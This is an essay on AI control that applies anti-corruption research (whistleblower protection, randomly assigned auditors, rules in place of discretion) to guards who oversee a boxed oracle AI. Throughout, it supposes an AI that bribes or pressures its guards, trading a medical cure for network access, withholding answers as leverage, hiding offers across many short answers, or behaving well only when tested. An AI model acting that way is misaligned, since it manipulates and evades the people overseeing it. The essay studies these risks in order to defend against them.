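Even a guard with nothing to hide may keep quiet if reporting will hurt her. The system might stop giving her the extra help she relies on, or colleagues who wanted the cure might make her life unpleasant. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies what an employer can do when a wrongdoer threatens to punish whoever reports him.

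If the employer investigates only after a complaint, every investigation reveals that somebody complained. When only one person could have complained, the wrongdoer knows whom to punish. He can also easily threaten that person beforehand, because if the threat works, nobody complains and he never has to carry it out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the employer has to sometimes investigate when nobody has complained, so that an investigation reveals less about whether anyone did.

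Suppose a guard complains in 10% of weeks. If the laboratory investigates in 60% of the weeks with a complaint and 30% of the weeks without one, the probability that a given investigation followed a complaint is:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

The guard can now plausibly deny having said anything. A laboratory could hardly ignore 40% of its guards' complaints about bribery, but it doesn't have to, because what an investigation reveals depends only on the ratio between the rates of investigation with and without a complaint. If the laboratory investigates after every complaint and in half of the other weeks, the ratio is still two to one and the probability is still 18%. The laboratory would, however, carry out a great many investigations that find nothing.

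Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend doing this in stages: the employer should first give people enough cover that they start to complain, and then investigate more often while keeping the ratio the same. They also warn against treating a lack of complaints as good news. On the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers could retaliate for bad ratings, 99.1% of the feedback in one study was positive. If a director hears no complaints about the system for a year, the guards may be honest and the system harmless, or the guards may be afraid to complain.

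### Auditors the company doesn't choose

None of these rules helps if the developer's managers don't want to know about problems. A developer that earns money from a system has a reason to choose agreeable guards and ignore the others. Outside auditors are the usual remedy, but money can influence their judgment too.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied the problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

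The economists ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and changed how audits worked for about half of them. They assigned auditors at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how accurate they had been.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants, which could no longer buy a clean report, cut their pollution. Plants were also assigned to the new rules at random, so the comparison is much more reliable than the usual before-and-after study. But it can't show how much each change contributed, because the economists introduced most of them together.

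AI developers agreed in 2026 to accept outside evaluators and auditors. How independent these outsiders are depends on who selects and pays them. An evaluator whom the developer picks, pays and can drop next year is in the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform. An evaluator who refuses payment still depends on the developer for access to the system, and a developer that grants access voluntarily can give it to a friendlier evaluator next time.

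A scheme modelled on the experiment would take both decisions away from the developer. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or another independent body could choose each system's evaluator at random from a list of qualified ones. A second team would repeat a random share of the evaluations. If it repeated one in five, an evaluator who falsified ten would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them repeated.

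AI is harder to audit than a chimney for two reasons. First, when a technician repeats a pollution measurement, the plant owner's wishes don't affect the reading. But a hostile AI that behaves well for the first team will probably behave well for the second, so two honest evaluators can agree and both be wrong. Rechecking catches an evaluator who lies about her results, but not one who used a bad test. Second, few people may have both the skills and the security clearance to evaluate the most capable systems, and choosing evaluators at random doesn't protect much when there are only three to choose from.

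Paying evaluators from a central fund removes the developer's hold over them, but it doesn't prevent the system itself from rewarding them. An evaluator who reads the system's answers is also a guard, and a cure would help her sick child as much as it would the reviewer's. The rules about reporting benefits and recording decisions separately should therefore apply to her too.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that an AI system is safe enough to use. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and an evaluator such as a regulator or an industry committee assesses it. Clymer and colleagues also want evaluators to consider a "risk case" that argues the opposite, as in a trial, and want auditors to keep checking the safety case after approval, with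 the power to withdraw approval if the argument fails.

Clymer and colleagues include people as well as software in what the developer has to analyse, such as the contractors who review a system's flagged outputs, so guards belong in the safety case too. They give 0.1% as an example of a tolerable probability of catastrophe. If all five guards must give in for a catastrophe to happen, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the probability is 0.001%, 100 times lower than that limit. But if one offer in a hundred would persuade all five, the probability is at least 1%, which exceeds the limit even before the evaluator considers other causes of failure.

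An evaluator should therefore ask for evidence that the guards decide independently. The laboratory could send them test requests that ought to be refused and record their private answers. If two independent guards each approve 10 of 100 such requests, their approvals should overlap on about one request. If they overlap on eight, the second guard adds very little protection.

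## Getting useful answers without letting guards bargain

Splitting a decision among five guards makes each guard's approval worth less to the system, but still worth something. The laboratory could make the approval worthless, so that a bribed guard would have nothing to give in return. It could also restrict the system's answers so that they have no room for an offer.

### Taking away the guard's discretion

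Klitgaard (1998), in *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, sums up the conditions for corruption in a formula:

C = M + D − A

The risk of corruption is highest when an official alone controls something people want, decides by her own judgement who gets it, and answers to nobody.

The formula is a rule of thumb, since nobody can measure its terms. *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"*, a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, calls it "affirmatively misleading and therefore dangerous". The plus signs are odd, because an official with complete discretion over something nobody wants has nothing to sell, yet the formula gives her a high score. But it works well enough as a checklist. Joint decisions reduce a guard's monopoly and outside auditors make her more accountable, which leaves her discretion to address.

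The laboratory can remove the guards' power to grant network access by writing down in advance when the system may have a connection. For example, it could allow connections only to certain databases, and only after two outside teams have tested the system. Software then checks each request against these conditions, so a bribed guard cannot approve a request that fails.

Even rare exceptions would undermine this. In the two-move game, the system gained 100 from the concession and lost 1 by providing the reward. Suppose a share *q* of guards would grant the concession in return, and a willing guard can get round the rule with probability *r*. The system then gains 100 × *q* × *r* − 1 on average by providing the reward first. If half the guards are willing, it breaks even when *r* is 2% and has a reason to bargain if *r* is any higher.

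Whoever writes and revises the conditions now has the discretion that the guard has lost, so the laboratory should give this job to people who never read the system's answers.

### What happened when officials lost their discretion

Experiments with tax officials give some idea of what rules can achieve. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared two ways of valuing property for tax in Dakar, Senegal. They randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods either to officials who used their own judgement or to an algorithm that calculated values from satellite images and from building features that officials recorded. Certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark.

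The algorithm's errors were 45% smaller than the officials'. A version that ignored everything the officials had recorded did better still, with errors 56% smaller, because the officials had recorded some features wrongly. When officials relied on their own judgement, they undervalued expensive houses so heavily that the top fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, compared with 3.8% for the bottom fifth.

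Bribery probably doesn't explain that pattern, because the officials also undervalued expensive houses when the researchers showed them photographs and they had nothing to gain. They valued the same house 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. The study therefore supports using rules to remedy ignorance and misplaced sympathy, but provides little evidence about corruption. A guard who fills in a checklist can make similar mistakes, so software should be able to verify the conditions without her.

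A rule can also keep the two sides apart. *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Okunogbe and Pouliquen, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,498 firms in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, where firms usually handed their tax declarations to an official in person. A random group of firms got help filing online instead. On average, online filing had no significant effect on bribes, but firms that the tax authority considered unlikely to evade tax paid fewer, probably because officials had fewer chances to extort money from them.

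Firms that the authority considered likely to evade paid twice as much tax once they filed online, which suggests that friendly officials had been helping them to pay less. But 22% of the likely evaders in the group that received help went back to paper within six months, compared with 9% of the other firms. After a year there was no significant effect on bribes. People who both gain from meeting will keep meeting if the rules let them. The same applies to a guard and a system that can both gain from trading, so the laboratory has to make the safer channel compulsory.

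Discretion is sometimes worth keeping, though. Random assignment had helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, but it worked badly for choosing which plants to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the rate of inspections at some plants, with the regulator assigning the extra ones at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because random inspections found fewer of the worst polluters. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information.

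Senegal's tax inspectors also did better than an algorithm at choosing whom to audit. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, let inspectors choose half of the country's annual tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm choose the rest. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' and didn't reduce corruption. In an earlier abstract, Bachas and colleagues reported a shortfall of 89%, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

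An algorithm was better than officials at valuing houses but worse at finding tax evaders. An assessor can establish what a house is worth, so the researchers could calibrate the valuation algorithm on 4,916 known values. Nobody had a similar list of hidden evasion, but experienced inspectors knew where to look. Rules work well when someone can describe the right decision in advance, while judgement is better at noticing what nobody expected.

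A guard approves connections and watches for strange answers. Fixed conditions can govern the approvals, but spotting a strange answer takes judgment. The laboratory should therefore remove her discretion over approvals while leaving her free to stop a request or raise an alarm. She could still accept a reward for staying silent. To prevent that, the laboratory can require her to report anything that looks like an offer, and have a colleague reread some of the answers. Klitgaard warns that controls can cost more than the corruption they prevent, so the colleague might reread only a random tenth.

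### Rules for asking questions

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed rules for questioning an oracle, each of which blocks a different part of a bargain. Questioners should ask narrow questions, avoid long undirected conversations, publish their questions and have them approved in advance, and prefer answers that people can check and reverse.

Narrow questions leave the AI little room to make an offer. The answer to "Which of these 40 compounds binds most strongly to this protein?" should be the name of a compound. If it also contains a treatment for the reader's daughter, the extra text stands out, and a colleague or a simple program can remove it before the reader sees it. An open question such as "How could you help us?" is practically an invitation to make an offer.

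Long conversations give the system and its guard a chance to negotiate, because the system needs several messages to find out what the guard wants, name its terms and answer his doubts. They also let the two trade in small instalments, which allows even selfish partners to rely on each other. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, recommends resetting the system after each run. The system then has no record of which guard took a reward earlier, so it can't repay him or threaten to expose him unless he reminds it.

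Publishing the questions prevents the reviewer from privately asking about his daughter's illness. He also can't accept an offer through the wording of his next question, because his colleagues approved that wording before the AI made the offer. But a chemist who learns something surprising has to wait before she can follow it up, and a company that publishes its questions also reveals its research plans.

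Checking the answers protects against lures but not against real bribes. Reversibility is more useful against bribes, because a concession that the laboratory can later undo is worth less to the system. It also limits the harm from a bad answer. If a drug turns out to be harmful, for example, doctors can stop prescribing it. Genetically modified mosquitoes lack this safeguard because nobody can recall them after release.

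*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds a way of testing answers. People randomly choose which answers to test after the system has given them, so it can't behave well only when it expects a test. If 1,000 answers chosen this way contain no errors or bribes, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the system's answers contain either. This result is reassuring about ordinary mistakes but less so about bribes, because a laboratory that reads 10,000 answers a year could still receive up to about 30 bribes, and one may be enough to sway a guard. The method also works only for questions that people could eventually answer themselves.

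### A system that gains nothing when people read its answer

All these rules depend on guards who follow them. Armstrong and O'Rourke change the system's incentives instead. Their *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The laboratory asks for a number that it will be able to measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The system gives its answer, *o*. The laboratory hides a small random share of answers, say 1%.
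3. If the answer is one of the hidden ones, no human ever sees it. A program waits for the true value, *f*, and rewards the system according to how close *o* was.
4. Otherwise, the laboratory switches the system off with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read the answer.

A common choice for the reward in step 3 is −(*f* − *o*)². Suppose the system expects a price of either 80 or 120, with equal probability. If it answers 100, its reward is −400 whichever price occurs. If it answers 120, its average reward is −800. It does best by honestly reporting the average price it expects.

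Suppose the system offers the guard a bribe instead of answering. In 99% of cases a guard reads the offer and may accept it, but by then the laboratory has switched the system off and fixed its reward at zero. In the other 1%, nobody reads the offer. The concession that was worth 100 in the two-move game is now worth nothing, so the system's average gain from providing a reward first falls from 100*q* − 1 to −1, however many guards would return the favour. If adding an offer did not reduce the system's payoff, the system would be indifferent to adding one, so the laboratory should still keep the number and throw away any other text.

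The design depends on strong assumptions. The system's only goal must be this reward, and that goal must not extend past the moment the laboratory switches it off. A system that picked up another goal in training, such as getting online, would still gain by bribing its guards. The scoring program must also be impossible to manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one system's answer and then asking a second system the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second system's answer.

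Useful answers also become harder to get. The system predicts what will happen if nobody reads its forecast, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulation where published forecasts partly come true. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. It learned only from the hidden ones. A laboratory that hides 1% of answers has to ask 50,000 questions to give its system 500 answers to learn from.

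Medical questions are also expensive because the laboratory has to find out whether an answer was right even when it hides that answer. Suppose its chemists have proposed 1,000 compounds, and it asks the AI how each will perform in a test on human cells. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, the laboratory has to run ten tests on average for predictions that nobody will see.

### A system with too few words to make an offer

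Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* may still gain from bribing its guards, but it has almost no way to offer a bribe. The laboratory lists the answers it considers safe, and the system picks one. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". If the laboratory needs longer answers, it estimates the length of the shortest dangerous message and allows only messages shorter than that.

A choice among 32 answers carries 5 bits of information, since 2⁵ = 32. One letter from an alphabet of 26 carries about 4.7 bits, so the system can send roughly one letter, which is too little to describe a cure and say what it wants in return.

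The system gets its reward after people have acted on the answer. Suppose the list contains five companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. If the chosen company finishes in place *r*, the reward is (5 − *r*)/4, which is 1 for the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. For questions without an obvious score, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing the system's choice with a random one. A laboratory that asks which research project to fund can fund both and reward the system for the difference in results.

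People hear the answer before the outcome occurs, so the system can make a prediction come true by giving it. If it predicts that a share will rise, for example, investors may buy the share and push up its price. The design therefore suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

A system could also spread a dangerous message over many short answers that are each harmless. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry as much information as about 210 letters, which is enough for an offer. To prevent this, the system must care only about the reward for its current answer. Two systems that each supply half of an answer could also split a message between them, unless the laboratory can check the first half, reward the first system and shut it down before starting the second.

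This restricts what such a system can design. The chemist can use forty yes-or-no answers to find the best of a trillion molecules, if each answer identifies which half of the remaining molecules contains it. But she can't check the twelfth answer until she has all forty.

| Task | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast a share price | Possible, but the forecast ignores its own effect on investors | Possible as a choice between price ranges, but may fulfil itself |
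| Pick the best of 32 known drugs to test | Possible if the laboratory tests drugs even when it hides the answer | Possible |
| Design a new drug | Very hard, because machines would have to make and test it without anyone reading the formula | Very hard, because the formula is too long |
| Prove a theorem | Possible, because a program such as Lean can score a hidden proof | Very hard, because the proof is too long |

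A guard can also write the offer into the question, so that a low-bandwidth system only has to accept it. If the guard types "Will you cure my daughter if I open the connection?", a one-bit answer of "yes" completes the bargain. Limiting the answers therefore helps little unless someone other than the guard approves the questions.

### Asking for the cure without trading for it

Under these rules, the reviewer can still seek help for his daughter. He tells the laboratory about her illness and proposes a question about treatments. A colleague with no personal interest words the question, the laboratory approves it, and the colleague reads the answer. If the answer names a promising drug, chemists test it, and the girl gets it on the same terms as any other patient. This isn't a trade, because the reviewer gives nothing in return for the answer.

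Suppose the system instead answers that it will reveal the drug once it has a network connection. The colleague reports the offer and refuses it. She doesn't propose other terms or ask for more details about the drug, because either would begin a negotiation. She refuses even if she is sure the drug works, since being sure doesn't give her the right to decide.

Some requests for access are innocent, and the laboratory can test which ones are. For example, if the system asks for a connection to a database of protein structures, the laboratory can copy the database onto the system's own computers. If the system needed only the data, it can then finish the work. If it still asks for a live connection, the guard should report the request as an offer.

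### If the system withholds the cure

No rule about questions can force a system to answer. If it can't trade with a guard, it may withhold the cure, and the reviewer's daughter may die.

But withholding an answer is worthwhile only if somebody might give in. Suppose the system gains 2 by answering an ordinary question well. If it withholds the answer, it gains 100 with probability *s*, the chance that someone eventually grants the connection. Answering is better when 100*s* is less than 2, which means *s* is below 2%. If guards never give in, a system that understands this has no reason to hold out. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to hold out even if guards might give in, because it can't earn anything from a concession.

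The laboratory may not know that the system is withholding something, because "Undetermined" looks the same whether the system can't answer or won't. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests catching lies by putting the same question to several different systems that can't communicate. This also breaks the system's monopoly on the cure, because once one system has supplied the formula, the others gain no leverage by withholding it. The method fails if the systems are so alike that they all withhold the formula.

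If no other system has the cure, only the principal may decide whether to bargain for it. The guard's refusal doesn't bind the laboratory's directors, who can still offer the system something safer than a connection. The proposals for rewarding honest AI systems rely on the same authority.

A weakness of this reply is that the system can try to tempt the directors instead, and they may have sick children too. But the guard can give them a plain summary of the terms, without the system's own words or arguments, and a director whose family would benefit can leave the decision to the others.

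The directors also have to consider the next offer, because every trade they accept raises *s*. In the earlier example, opening the connection a year early saved a million lives. If that success led the system to withhold one more cure of the same value for a year, a million other people would die waiting for it, and the trade would have saved no lives on balance, even if the connection had been safe.
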